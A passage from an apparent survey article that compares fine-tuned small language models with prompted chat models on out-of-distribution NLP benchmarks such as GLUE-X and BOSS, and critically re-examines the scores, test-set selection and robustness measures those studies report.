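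| Task | ELECTRA-large, Llama's items | Llama 2, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.42 | 90.56 |
| MNLI | 87.29 | 34.30 |
| QNLI | 82.69 | 66.85 |
| RTE | 78.84 | 60.77 |
| MRPC | 37.59 | 36.20 |
| QQP | 77.18 | 51.57 |
| STS-B | 80.74 | 37.12 |
| CoLA | 45.73 | 6.94 |

Llama 2 loses to ELECTRA-large on every task and performs at chance on MNLI. The nearly equal scores on MRPC are weak evidence of Llama 2's ability, because its sample has 2,604 items compared with ChatGPT's 6,000, and ELECTRA-large scores 26 points lower on the smaller sample.

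### Other measurements of ChatGPT on inference

A few months earlier, in *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) had reached almost the opposite conclusion about inference, writing that ChatGPT outperforms all BERT-style models on these tasks "by a large margin". They compared the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, zero-shot, with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on GLUE's full training sets. The test items also came from GLUE, so the small models were tested in-distribution.

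Zhong and colleagues sampled 25 items per label, which makes 50 for RTE and 75 for each section of MNLI. ChatGPT beat RoBERTa-large by two items on RTE, 88.0 to 84.0, and by one item on the matched section of MNLI, 89.3 to 88.0. On the mismatched section it came last with 81.3, one item behind BERT-base.

They later ran ChatGPT on all of RTE's validation data, where it scored 83.8. In GLUE-X, RoBERTa-large scores 84.48 on the same data and ELECTRA-large 88.45, so ChatGPT no longer leads. But ChatGPT reached 89.9 when the prompt included five examples with step-by-step reasoning. Across all the GLUE tasks, zero-shot ChatGPT averaged 78.7, close to BERT-base's 79.2 but well below RoBERTa-large's 87.8.

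Small samples explain the apparent lead over RoBERTa but not the difference from the SuperContext results. ChatGPT scored 81.3 on MNLI-mismatched in one experiment and 43.85 in the other, both zero-shot. The margin of error on 75 items is about 9 points, so most of the 37-point gap must have another cause. Possible causes include the model version, the prompt wording and how replies were handled.

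Two other teams tested similar models on MNLI. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used 3,000 validation items as the baseline for a study of shortcuts. *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave text-davinci-003 many more examples than the other teams did.

| Experiment | Model | Examples in prompt | MNLI test items | Accuracy |
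|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, SuperContext | gpt-3.5-turbo | 0 | 3,000, mismatched | 43.85 |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0 | 3,000 | 56.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | 3,000 | 61.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, SuperContext | gpt-3.5-turbo | 16 | 3,000, mismatched | 64.77 |
| Yang and colleagues, GLUE-X | gpt-3.5-turbo | 3 | 1,000, ID | 72.25 |
| Zhong and colleagues | ChatGPT, January 2023 | 0 | 75, mismatched | 81.3 |
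| Xu and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | 32 | all mismatched | 82.39 |

The zero-shot score in the SuperContext paper is the lowest of the seven, so it is a poor estimate of what ChatGPT could do on MNLI. But all seven scores are below the 89.13 that ELECTRA-large achieves on the mismatched section. It is therefore much more certain that ELECTRA-large does better than ChatGPT on this task than how much better it does.

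Models other than ChatGPT also gain a lot from added examples. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models before any chat training. Accuracy on MNLI, SNLI, HANS and ANLI was poor with no examples, improved significantly with one, and levelled off at around ten.

However, examples don't solve the problem on HANS. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on 9,000 HANS items. Zero-shot, it averaged 65% accuracy on pairs that are entailments and 61% on pairs that are not. With three MNLI examples in the prompt, it reached 94% on the entailments but fell to 24% on the others. Its overall accuracy with those examples was 59%, about the same as the 58.20 that ChatGPT scored with 16 RTE examples in the SuperContext paper. GPT-4 did far better, averaging about 90% with or without examples, so HANS was not difficult for all chat models, even in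 2024.

Some newer models have also caught up on MNLI. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored 87.8 on MNLI's in-distribution data. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9 zero-shot, and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 89.3. But GPT-4o scored 81.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 74.2, and the reasoning model Grok 4.7 only 71.8, on a sample of 400 items. On RTE, where RoBERTa-base has 2,500 training examples and scored 70.8, all eight large models scored at least 80.

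*ltzGLUE* (2026), a benchmark for Luxembourgish, shows a similar pattern in a language with little labelled data. In its tests, fine-tuned encoders beat prompted models on structurally complex tasks. The prompted models were competitive mainly on topic classification and entailment, and their answers varied considerably between runs and prompts.

### Showing the small model's answer to the chat model

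If the two kinds of model make different mistakes, combining them might work better than using either alone. Xu and colleagues tried this on in-distribution (ID) data with a method called SuperICL. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on a GLUE task and put 32 training examples in a prompt for text-davinci-003. Each example included RoBERTa's predicted label, its confidence (the probability it gave that label) and the correct label. They then added the test item with RoBERTa's prediction and confidence, and text-davinci-003 produced the final label.

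SuperICL scored higher than RoBERTa-large on every GLUE task, but usually only slightly. Accuracy on MRPC rose from 83.09 to 86.03, while the gains on QQP and CoLA were 0.03 and 0.02 points. Xu and colleagues report an average of 89.90 for SuperICL and 88.68 for RoBERTa-large, but the eight SuperICL scores they list average only 87.54. They also report that the large model changed 0.22% of RoBERTa's answers on MNLI, too few to produce the reported gain of 0.63 points.

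SuperContext adapts the idea to OOD tests. In its simplest form, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune ELECTRA-large on the ID training data.
2. Run it on an OOD test item to get a predicted label and a confidence.
3. Write a prompt that contains the task instructions, the test item, the label and the confidence.
4. Take the chat model's reply as the final answer.

The prompt includes ELECTRA's prediction for the chat model to use "as a reference to aid your judgment". ChatGPT received no solved examples in this version. Llama 2, which follows instructions less reliably, did best when the prompt also included 16 ID examples with ELECTRA's predictions and confidences. An optional request for ChatGPT to explain which examples and words had influenced it lowered the average to 78.77.

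Adding ELECTRA's predictions to the prompt raised ChatGPT's average from 66.67 to 80.05, but ELECTRA-large alone scored 79.86, so the combination gained only 0.19 points over the small model. Recalculating ELECTRA's average from its 15 separate scores reduces that gain to 0.13 points. Nearly all of ChatGPT's improvement came from accepting ELECTRA's answers. It reversed only 3.02% of them, about 1,320 out of 43,728, and 57.88% of its reversals were correct.

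| Task | Answers reversed | Reversals that were correct | ELECTRA-large | SuperContext | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.81% | 71.13% | 94.84 | 95.19 | +0.35 |
| MNLI | 1.10% | 42.42% | 87.30 | 87.24 | −0.06 |
| QNLI | 15.11% | 50.81% | 82.66 | 82.91 | +0.25 |
| RTE | 3.92% | 53.93% | 78.45 | 78.71 | +0.26 |
| MRPC | 1.40% | 82.14% | 63.60 | 63.87 | +0.27 |
| QQP | 1.92% | 68.70% | 78.08 | 78.65 | +0.57 |
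| STS-B | 8.27% | 53.23% | 80.74 | 78.75 | −1.99 |
| CoLA | 2.87% | 74.42% | 40.29 | 41.47 | +1.18 |

About a third of all the reversals were on QNLI, which has 2,866 test items. ChatGPT reversed 433 of ELECTRA's answers there. With only two labels, every reversal either corrects a mistake or spoils a correct answer. ChatGPT corrected 220 mistakes and spoiled 213 correct answers, a net gain of seven items. As a share of the test set, this is

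15.11% × (0.5081 − 0.4919) ≈ 0.245%

or about a quarter of a point, which matches the change in the table. ChatGPT was therefore barely better than a coin toss at deciding when ELECTRA was wrong on this task. It was more selective on sentiment, where it changed fewer than 1% of the answers and was right about most of them.

ChatGPT's answers seem to differ from ELECTRA's because of the confidence scores in the prompt. When Yang and colleagues removed them from the SuperContext prompt, the task scores matched ELECTRA's to two decimal places on seven of the eight tasks. On the eighth, MNLI, the score fell from 87.24 to 77.21. The effect of confidence scores varies across studies. *Improving In-Context Learning with Small Language Model Ensembles* (2024), which extends SuperICL to several small models, found that removing them lowered performance most on SST-2, MRPC and CoLA and least on MNLI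 and a medical question-answering dataset.

Deferring to ELECTRA hurts ChatGPT's results where ELECTRA is weak. When ELECTRA is trained on MRPC and tested on QQP, SuperContext, which shows ELECTRA's answers to ChatGPT, scores 55.06, almost 15 points below the 69.94 that ChatGPT scores alone. Using the better of ELECTRA and zero-shot ChatGPT on each test set would give an average of about 81.0, a point higher than SuperContext. But a developer would need some labelled data from each new source to know which model to use.

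Xu and colleagues saw the same problem on ANLI, the adversarial inference set. Their RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI, scored 30.78 on ANLI, slightly below chance for three labels. The large model scored 54.69 with MNLI examples in its prompt, but only 47.44 when the prompt also included RoBERTa's predictions. In both cases the small model's predictions were least reliable on data unlike its training set, which is where a developer would most want the chat model to correct them.

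The gain looks larger for Llama 2. With SuperContext and 16 examples, it averages 79.08, 2.24 points above ELECTRA-large on the same items. All of this gain comes from MRPC, where the score rises from 37.59 to 54.63. No other task changes by more than about half a point. Yet the SuperContext paper reports that Llama 2 reversed only 2.05% of ELECTRA's answers on MRPC. It is hard to see how so few changes could add 17 points, so the evidence that Llama 2 improved on ELECTRA is weak.

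A cheaper way to combine the models is to call the large one only when the small one has low confidence. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) tested this on written survey answers, using a RoBERTa-based model to sort them by topic and GPT-3.5 to handle only those for which the small model's confidence was below 0.5. This reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the inference cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. That threshold would not work for most GLUE-X tasks because they have only two labels, so the more probable label always has a probability of at least 0.5 and the large model would never receive an item. Even a threshold of 0.9 would send only a minority of items to the large model, because ELECTRA's confidence is above 0.9 on most GLUE-X items, including the many from unfamiliar sources.

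## BOSS: test sets chosen because fine-tuned models fail on them

ELECTRA-large scores higher than ChatGPT on most of the GLUE-X tests. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023; not the Yuan whose team tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on HANS) used a benchmark called BOSS and reached a different conclusion. They recommend a fine-tuned model for ID texts and a large model with in-context learning for OOD texts. Their scores support the OOD recommendation on some tasks and contradict it on others, and their choice of test sets probably explains part of the large models' lead.

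BOSS covers five tasks, each with one training set and three OOD test sets. Three are scored by accuracy: sentiment, inference, and toxicity detection, in which the model labels a comment toxic or benign. The other two are scored by F1. In named entity recognition, the model marks the names in a sentence and gives each one a type, such as person or organisation. In extractive question answering, it answers a question by copying words from a passage.

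### The three selection rules

Yuan and colleagues criticise GLUE-X for choosing datasets by popularity. They used three rules instead, which they also list on their code page, *ood nlp*:

1. The training set must be large and varied enough to teach the task.
2. The datasets for a task must come from different sources, and their texts shouldn't be too similar.
3. The OOD sets must be challenging, so a model fine-tuned on the training set should lose a lot of accuracy on them.

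To apply the second rule, they converted the texts to vectors with the SimCSE model and compared the datasets in pairs. A dataset scores 100 against itself, and unrelated datasets score near zero. To apply the third, they fine-tuned a model on the training set and tested it on every candidate. They used T5-large for most tasks and DeBERTa, an encoder, for entity recognition.

For sentiment, Yuan and colleagues chose Amazon reviews for training because the collection is very large and spans 29 product categories. One-star reviews count as negative, three-star reviews as neutral and five-star reviews as positive, and the training set has 10,000 of each. The fine-tuned model scores 90.94 on other Amazon reviews. They then kept three OOD sets whose texts differ from Amazon's and on which accuracy falls sharply: SST (sentences from film reviews, 75.16), SemEval (tweets, 49.90) and DynaSent (47.38).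 DynaSent combines difficult sentences found with the help of sentiment classifiers and sentences written by people who tried to fool the classifiers. Yuan and colleagues rejected other candidates, including the IMDb and Yelp reviews that appear in GLUE-X.

The appendix gives the fine-tuned model's score on every candidate for the other four tasks.

| Task | Training set | OOD sets kept | Candidates rejected |
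|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Civil Comments | AdvCivil 57.47, Implicit Hate 63.77, ToxiGen 68.83 | AbuseAnalyzer 74.41, HSOL 75.98, Hate Speech 80.43, OLID 85.00 |
| Inference | MNLI | ANLI 36.19, ContractNLI 37.06, WANLI 63.32 | CB 63.40, DocNLI 75.67, BioNLI 77.63, SNLI 87.32 |
| Question answering | SQuAD | SearchQA 37.47, AdvQA 51.19, NewsQA 63.77 | NaturalQuestions 64.54, TriviaQA 73.15, HotpotQA 74.08, SQuAD Shifts 89.02 |
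| Entity recognition | Few-NERD | WNUT 45.45, E-NER 48.01, CoNLL 69.10 | CrossNER 66.63 |

In each of toxicity, inference and question answering, the three sets Yuan and colleagues kept are the three with the lowest scores. But they gave other reasons for some rejections. For example, they dropped OLID and AbuseAnalyzer for being too similar to Civil Comments, and HotpotQA and TriviaQA because both come from Wikipedia, as SQuAD does.

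But the team made exceptions to the similarity rule for difficult sets. AdvCivil has a similarity of 95 to Civil Comments because they made it from that dataset by adding typos and distracting sentences. AdvQA has a similarity of 96 to SQuAD, since people wrote its questions to expose the weaknesses of models trained on SQuAD. WANLI is based on MNLI and has a similarity of 85 to it. Each of the three is the candidate most similar to its task's training set. SQuAD Shifts has the texts least similar to SQuAD's, with passages from the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon as well as Wikipedia, but the team rejected it because the model still scored 89.02 on it.

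### Scores on the 15 OOD sets

The large models in the main comparison are OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The scores below are for prompts that include solved examples from the ID training set.

| Task | OOD set | Texts | Fine-tuned model | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to be hard | 47.38 | 74.88 | 77.18 |
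| Sentiment | SemEval | Tweets | 49.90 | 68.88 | 65.26 |
| Sentiment | SST | Film reviews | 75.16 | 77.23 | 75.07 |
| Toxicity | AdvCivil | Altered comments | 50.67 | 65.98 | 80.56 |
| Toxicity | Implicit Hate | Tweets | 62.29 | 61.96 | 54.67 |
| Toxicity | ToxiGen | Machine-written statements | 65.74 | 77.00 | 76.07 |
| Inference | ANLI | Items written to fool models | 36.19 | 50.88 | 49.47 |
| Inference | ContractNLI | Contracts | 37.06 | 55.33 | 49.59 |
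| Inference | WANLI | Items written by a model and revised by people | 63.32 | 53.32 | 49.47 |
| Entity recognition | CoNLL | Reuters news | 69.10 | 57.08 | 57.02 |
| Entity recognition | E-NER | Legal documents | 48.01 | 46.27 | 38.77 |
| Entity recognition | WNUT | Social media | 45.45 | 42.10 | 35.25 |
| Question answering | AdvQA | Questions written to fool models | 51.19 | 57.58 | 50.78 |
| Question answering | NewsQA | CNN articles | 63.77 | 54.79 | 50.37 |
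| Question answering | SearchQA | Quiz questions with search results | 37.47 | 69.55 | 64.10 |
| Average | | | 53.51 | 60.86 | 58.24 |

Yuan and colleagues write that large models do better on most of the OOD datasets. With ID examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 beats the fine-tuned model on nine of the 15, but gpt-3.5-turbo on only seven. Without examples, the counts are nine and eight. Three of the 30 comparisons in the table differ by less than half a point, so either model's count could easily change by one or two.

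The averages favour the large models more clearly because some of their wins are by wide margins. gpt-3.5-turbo leads the fine-tuned model by 30 points on DynaSent and 27 on SearchQA. The fine-tuned model's biggest lead over gpt-3.5-turbo is 14 points, on WANLI. The fine-tuned model also beats both large models on NewsQA, Implicit Hate and all three entity-recognition sets.

The results on ID tests are more one-sided. The fine-tuned model averages 88.4 over the five tasks, compared with 73.0 for text-davinci-003 and 67.8 for gpt-3.5-turbo. On entity recognition it scores 79.89, about twice gpt-3.5-turbo's 40.21, and it keeps part of this lead on the OOD sets. It learned Few-NERD's categories from 131,768 labelled sentences, and the team converted most of the OOD labels to the same categories. The chat model had to infer the categories from its instructions and a few examples.

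### Problems with the toxicity and contract scores

The paper gives two different sets of toxicity scores for what should be the same fine-tuned model. In the comparison with large models, the model scores 50.67 on AdvCivil, 62.29 on Implicit Hate and 65.74 on ToxiGen. In the selection experiment and the test of robustness methods, it scores 57.47, 63.77 and 68.83. The scores for the other four tasks are identical throughout. The paper also calls the reference model T5-base in one place, but the model's scores match those of T5-large in the selection experiment.

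As a later check, Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues (2024), in *SAFT*, fine-tuned T5-large and DeBERTa-large on the BOSS training sets again. Their toxicity scores are 64.28, 62.47 and 68.94. With these results, the three published AdvCivil scores for a fine-tuned T5-large span almost 14 points. None of these differences changes the winner on any toxicity set. If the new scores replace the old ones for all five tasks, text-davinci-003 still wins nine sets, while gpt-3.5-turbo wins eight and ties on SST.

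In the abstract in the NeurIPS 2023 proceedings, Yuan and colleagues still recommend large models for out-of-distribution texts and describe fine-tuning's in-distribution advantage as significant.

AdvCivil has a more serious problem, which shows up in the scores of weaker models. T0-3B, a version of T5 trained on many tasks written as prompts, scores 80.92 zero-shot on AdvCivil but 10.60 on Civil Comments. With two labels, a score of 10.60 means the opposite answers would have been right 89% of the time. LLaMA-7B with ID examples shows the reverse pattern, scoring 20.17 on AdvCivil and 89.70 on Civil Comments.

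The likely explanation is that T0-3B labelled almost everything toxic and LLaMA-7B almost everything benign. If so, roughly nine in ten Civil Comments items are benign and eight in ten AdvCivil items are toxic. A program that always answered "toxic" would then score about 80 on AdvCivil, the same as gpt-3.5-turbo. The chat model did not always answer "toxic", since it scored 76.10 on Civil Comments zero-shot. But its 30-point win on AdvCivil may largely reflect a tendency to call comments toxic, which would help if most AdvCivil items are toxic, unlike those in the ID test.

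The gpt-3.5-turbo win on ContractNLI is also less impressive than it looks. T0-3B and an untrained T5-3B both score exactly 46.29, probably because each gave the same answer to every item. gpt-3.5-turbo scores only three points more, at 49.59, and the fine-tuned model scores less, at 37.06. The contracts are nearly 90 times as long as MNLI's premises, so fine-tuning on MNLI included no texts close to that length.

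### T5-3B, LLaMA-7B and the source of the examples

Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned T5-3B, which has about four times as many parameters as T5-large and is too big to count as a small model here. It beats the fine-tuned reference model on 11 of the 15 OOD sets. The largest gain outside toxicity and entity recognition is on ANLI, where accuracy rises from 36.19 to 45.97. T5-3B does badly on entity recognition, scoring 46.80 even ID. The team had avoided T5 for that task in their main experiments because they lacked a good way to phrase the task as a prompt. Over the other four tasks, the OOD average is 53.3 for the reference model, 57.1 for T5-3B, 61.9 for gpt-3.5-turbo and 63.9 for text-davinci-003.

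These averages can hide large differences between runs. On SearchQA, T5-3B scores 34.75 in the BOSS paper but 26.60 when Nguyen and colleagues fine-tune it.

LLaMA-7B, which the team prompted but didn't fine-tune, scores far below the OpenAI models. With ID examples, it averages 34.6 over the 15 OOD sets and beats the fine-tuned reference only on DynaSent, Implicit Hate and SearchQA. It scores less than 1 on every entity-recognition set. The paper's recommendation of "large language models" for OOD texts therefore depends on two commercial models and doesn't hold for LLaMA-7B, the only open model of that size it tested.

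SearchQA is an exception. LLaMA-7B wins there even zero-shot, 45.80 to 37.47, though it trails by 34 points on SQuAD. Many of SearchQA's questions come from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so a model with broad general knowledge might answer correctly without finding the answer in the search results. Yuan and colleagues also caution that the large models' training data may have included some of the test sets.

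On ten of the OOD sets, the team could also fill the prompt with examples from the test set's own source. For instance, a prompt for DynaSent could contain solved examples from DynaSent's training data instead of Amazon reviews. The change made little difference on average:

| Model | Average with ID examples | Average with examples from the test source | Sets improved by examples from the test source |
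|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 61.4 | 60.4 | 3 of 10 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 58.6 | 59.7 | 6 of 10 |
| LLaMA-7B | 37.1 | 37.1 | 3 of 10 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that ID examples are generally more effective, though gpt-3.5-turbo's average is slightly higher with OOD examples. Question answering is the main exception. On NewsQA, gpt-3.5-turbo gained six points from NewsQA examples, perhaps because they showed how long an answer should be. The team suggests that differences in text length and question style are responsible.

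Calderon and colleagues define a shift for a prompted model as a difference in source between the examples in the prompt and the test text. If that difference caused the chat models' drops, taking the examples from the same source as the test text should recover some of the lost accuracy. On these ten sets it mostly didn't. The chat models' lower OOD scores therefore seem to come mainly from harder texts, or from label conventions that a handful of examples can't convey.

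### Methods for making fine-tuning more robust

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether five changes to the training procedure would help fine-tuned models, comparing each with ordinary fine-tuning on the same OOD sets. Two of the methods apply only to sentiment, toxicity and inference, which together have nine sets.

| Method | Change to training | OOD sets improved | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
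| FreeLB | Adds small changes to the word vectors that make each example harder | 9 of 15 | +0.9 |
| Label smoothing | Sets the target probability of the correct label slightly below 100% | 7 of 15 | −0.2 |
| Focal loss | Gives more weight to examples the model finds difficult | 8 of 15 | −0.4 |
| EDA | Adds training texts with some words replaced, inserted, moved or deleted | 2 of 9 | −1.3 |
| Ensemble | Uses a second model to absorb shortcuts, so that the main model relies on them less | 1 of 9 | −10.5 |

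FreeLB is the only method with a positive average, and almost half of its total gain comes from a six-point improvement on AdvCivil. The ensemble also hurts ID performance, cutting accuracy on Amazon from 90.94 to 50.72. Some of the published scores may be copying errors. EDA's four toxicity scores are identical to those of ordinary fine-tuning, and the ensemble scores exactly 17.79 on both ContractNLI and WANLI.

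Nguyen and colleagues did somewhat better by changing fewer weights. Their method, SAFT, calculates how strongly each weight affects the error on the training data, then updates only the most influential ones. On BOSS, they updated 0.025% to 0.05% of the weights. Average OOD scores on each task were 1.4 to 2.1 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

These gains are probably a little too high, because for most tasks the paper reports the setting with the best OOD results, which a developer without labelled OOD data couldn't identify. On inference, the improvement comes entirely from ContractNLI, which rises from 38.79 to 57.44, while ANLI falls by about seven points and WANLI by about six. On sentiment, SAFT reaches an OOD average of 58.3, still 14 points below gpt-3.5-turbo. No training method in either set of experiments comes close to removing the chat models' lead where it is large.

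### How the choice of tests affects the verdict

Yuan and colleagues chose hard shifts because they thought earlier tests were too easy to measure progress. After training on MNLI, T5-large scores 87.32 on SNLI, only two points below its in-distribution score, so a better training method would have little room to show an improvement. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) similarly argues that some popular pairs of training and test sets are outdated and unlikely to teach researchers much more about robustness. It also warns that some robustness evaluations are fragile.

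The argument works well for comparing ways of fine-tuning, since each method faces tests that were hard for a similar model. It works poorly for comparing fine-tuned models with chat models, because the team used only a fine-tuned model to decide which tests were hard. On the inference task, the fine-tuned T5-large averages 62.9 over all seven candidate OOD sets but only 45.5 over the three that the team kept. A second model that scored 62.9 on every candidate would have the same overall average, yet it would lead by 17 points on BOSS because of how the sets were chosen.

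When Nguyen and colleagues trained the models again, the average over the 15 sets was 54.6, almost the same as the 54.3 in the selection experiment. The sets are therefore consistently hard for this kind of model, and the low scores weren't caused by bad luck in a single training run.

BOSS's test sets don't seem to be unusually hard for chat models. Between its ID and OOD tests, gpt-3.5-turbo's average falls by 14% and text-davinci-003's by 17%, similar to their drops of about 15% on GLUE-X. The fine-tuned reference model's average falls by 39%, whereas T5-large's fell by 17% on GLUE-X. The two benchmarks cover different tasks, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable, but selecting test sets in a way that disadvantaged only fine-tuned models would produce this pattern.

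Four of the OOD sets (DynaSent, AdvCivil, ANLI and AdvQA) are adversarial, which makes them especially unfavourable to fine-tuned models. On the other 11, the fine-tuned model averages 56.1, gpt-3.5-turbo 56.0 and text-davinci-003 60.3. The fine-tuned model beats gpt-3.5-turbo on seven of these and text-davinci-003 on six. The four adversarial sets therefore account for all of gpt-3.5-turbo's lead in the overall average, but only part of text-davinci-003's.

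Yuan and colleagues didn't report chat-model scores on the candidates they rejected, but Yang and colleagues' GLUE-X comparison includes three of those datasets. ELECTRA-large and ChatGPT scored within about a point of each other on IMDb and Yelp, and ELECTRA-large led by 22 points on SNLI even when ChatGPT had 16 examples. Adding these datasets to BOSS would have made the overall result more favourable to fine-tuning.

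For entity recognition, the team had only five candidate datasets. One became the training set and another came from the same source, so they kept the other three without having to pick the hardest. The fine-tuned model beats the chat models on all three. That fits the selection explanation but isn't strong evidence for it, because the chat models also do poorly at this task on in-distribution (ID) data.

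Selection doesn't fully explain the chat models' lead, because both OpenAI models lead by at least 15 points on SemEval, which consists of ordinary tweets. Part of the reason may be that "neutral" means different things in the two datasets. Amazon's neutral texts are three-star reviews, which often mix praise with complaints, while a neutral tweet often expresses no opinion. A model fine-tuned on Amazon has learned the first meaning from 10,000 examples. GLUE-X avoids this problem because its sentiment tests have only positive and negative labels. This is one reason the same task can produce a tie in GLUE-X and a wide lead for chat models in BOSS.

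## Comparisons that separate model size from training method

ELECTRA-large and ChatGPT differ in size, pretraining data, instruction training and how they learn a task. Any of these could explain why one does better on out-of-distribution texts. Experiments that control for some of these differences suggest that the pretrained model matters more than the choice between fine-tuning and prompting, although fine-tuning a large model can lower its accuracy on difficult inference tests.

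### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is how far a model's OOD score lies above what its ID score would predict. The prediction comes from a line fitted to the scores of reference models, usually ordinary fine-tuned ones:

effective robustness = OOD score − (a + b × ID score)

where a is the line's intercept and b its slope. For the 19 fine-tuned models in GLUE-X, a is roughly −33.6 and b roughly 1.2. GPT-3.5 averaged 78.39 on the ID tests, so the line predicts an OOD score of 1.2 × 78.39 − 33.6, or about 60.5. GPT-3.5 actually scored 66.90, which gives it an effective robustness of about 6.4 points. The same calculation for ELECTRA-large predicts 73.4. Its actual score was 74.62, so its effective robustness is only about 1.2.

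By this measure GPT-3.5 is the more robust model, despite its lower OOD score. Effective robustness is therefore a poor guide for choosing a model, but it helps in studying causes because it can show that one way of adapting a model preserves more accuracy than expected from its ID score.

Effective robustness is misleading for models with much lower ID scores than the reference models. A program that guessed at random on balanced two-label tests would score 50 both ID and OOD. The GLUE-X line predicts an OOD score of 26.4, so the program would have an effective robustness of 23.6 points.

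### Question answering with 350 models

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied this measure to more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Most learned the task from SQuAD, either through fine-tuning or from one or four solved examples in a prompt. Others worked zero-shot. The team tested all the models on 15 other datasets, including NewsQA and SearchQA.

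Each score p was converted to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), before the line was fitted. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that the step from 90% to 95% is about as large as the step from 50% to 68%. The relationship between ID and OOD scores is closer to a straight line on this scale.

The fully fine-tuned models all lay close to one line, whether they were encoders, decoders or encoder-decoders. Size made little difference to effective robustness within the BERT and GPT-2 families, though neither family includes a model larger than about 1.5 billion parameters. FreeLB, the training method with the best average in BOSS, didn't move models above the line either.

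Zero-shot models and models using in-context learning were well above it. But the best fine-tuned model and the best in-context model had about the same out-of-distribution score, and the fine-tuned model was more than 10 points ahead on SQuAD. Prompting therefore led to a smaller drop in score, but not to better answers on the new datasets.

The prompted models might have done better OOD if they had seen the full passages. To save space, Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the passages in the solved examples to 100, so a model could not find an answer that came after the cut. This would matter most for datasets with long passages, such as NewsQA.

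The team tested the effect of fine-tuning more directly by training GPT models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples. With more examples, ID scores rose and effective robustness fell. Since the pretrained model stayed the same, its size and pretraining can't explain the change. The form of fine-tuning mattered too. After training on a few examples, models that learned to generate the answer from a prompt were more robust than models with a newly added output layer, which were no more robust than fully fine-tuned ones. One possible reason is that training a new layer distorts features from pretraining.

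On SearchQA, most prompted models had no advantage in effective robustness. The exceptions were GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and the largest OPT model (175 billion). Their advantage fits the large leads the OpenAI models had on SearchQA in BOSS.

### The same model, fine-tuned or prompted

Some earlier comparisons set GPT-3 against RoBERTa-large, which has about one five-hundredth as many parameters. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, removed this difference by testing both methods on the same models. They gave seven OPT models, all pretrained on the same data, 16 labelled examples each, either as training data or in a prompt. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples.

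The examples came from RTE or from a two-label version of MNLI. The OOD test was the part of HANS in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. A model that treated this overlap as a sign of entailment would score about 50%. The table shows the average number of points by which fine-tuning outscored in-context learning on HANS.

| OPT model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
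|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | +1 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning was clearly better at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and the two methods were about equal at 30 billion. Both methods scored close to 50% in the first four rows, so the small differences there mean little.

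In the same experiment, in-context learning with the 30-billion-parameter model beat fine-tuning of the 350-million-parameter model by 9 points with RTE examples and 7 points with MNLI examples. The difference in size might have misled a researcher who tested only those two combinations into concluding that prompting is more robust than fine-tuning.

The table doesn't support Mosbach and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning also performs better OOD at 30 billion parameters. The conclusion probably rests on their other results, for which they saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that did best on HANS. A developer would need a little labelled OOD data to do this. In a check with a 13-billion-parameter model, 50 examples were enough to tell the good versions from the bad ones.

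When the team repeated the RTE experiment with five Pythia models, fine-tuning scored between 0 and 8 points higher than in-context learning at the same model size. A third experiment took its examples from QQP and used adversarial paraphrases as the OOD test. It was uninformative because only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better than always answering with the most common QQP label.

However, OPT and Pythia do not represent chat models well. They were not trained to follow instructions, and the largest OPT model averaged only 61.7% on RTE itself with in-context learning, whereas GPT-3.5 scored 82.71% on RTE in GLUE-X. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning need not generalise worse than in-context learning, but it may underestimate how well in-context learning works in a stronger model.

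Two controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 repeat the comparison with newer models. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) used artificial languages to rule out contamination. Each language is a set of symbol strings that follow a fixed grammar, and a model has to give valid strings a higher probability than strings with one error. The team measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random valid string gets a better score than a random invalid one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

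The comparison covered 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512. With 32 examples in the prompt instead, average scores by model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. OPT and Pythia were near the bottom at 0.64 and 0.61, which is another reason to think that the models Mosbach and colleagues used were weak in-context learners.

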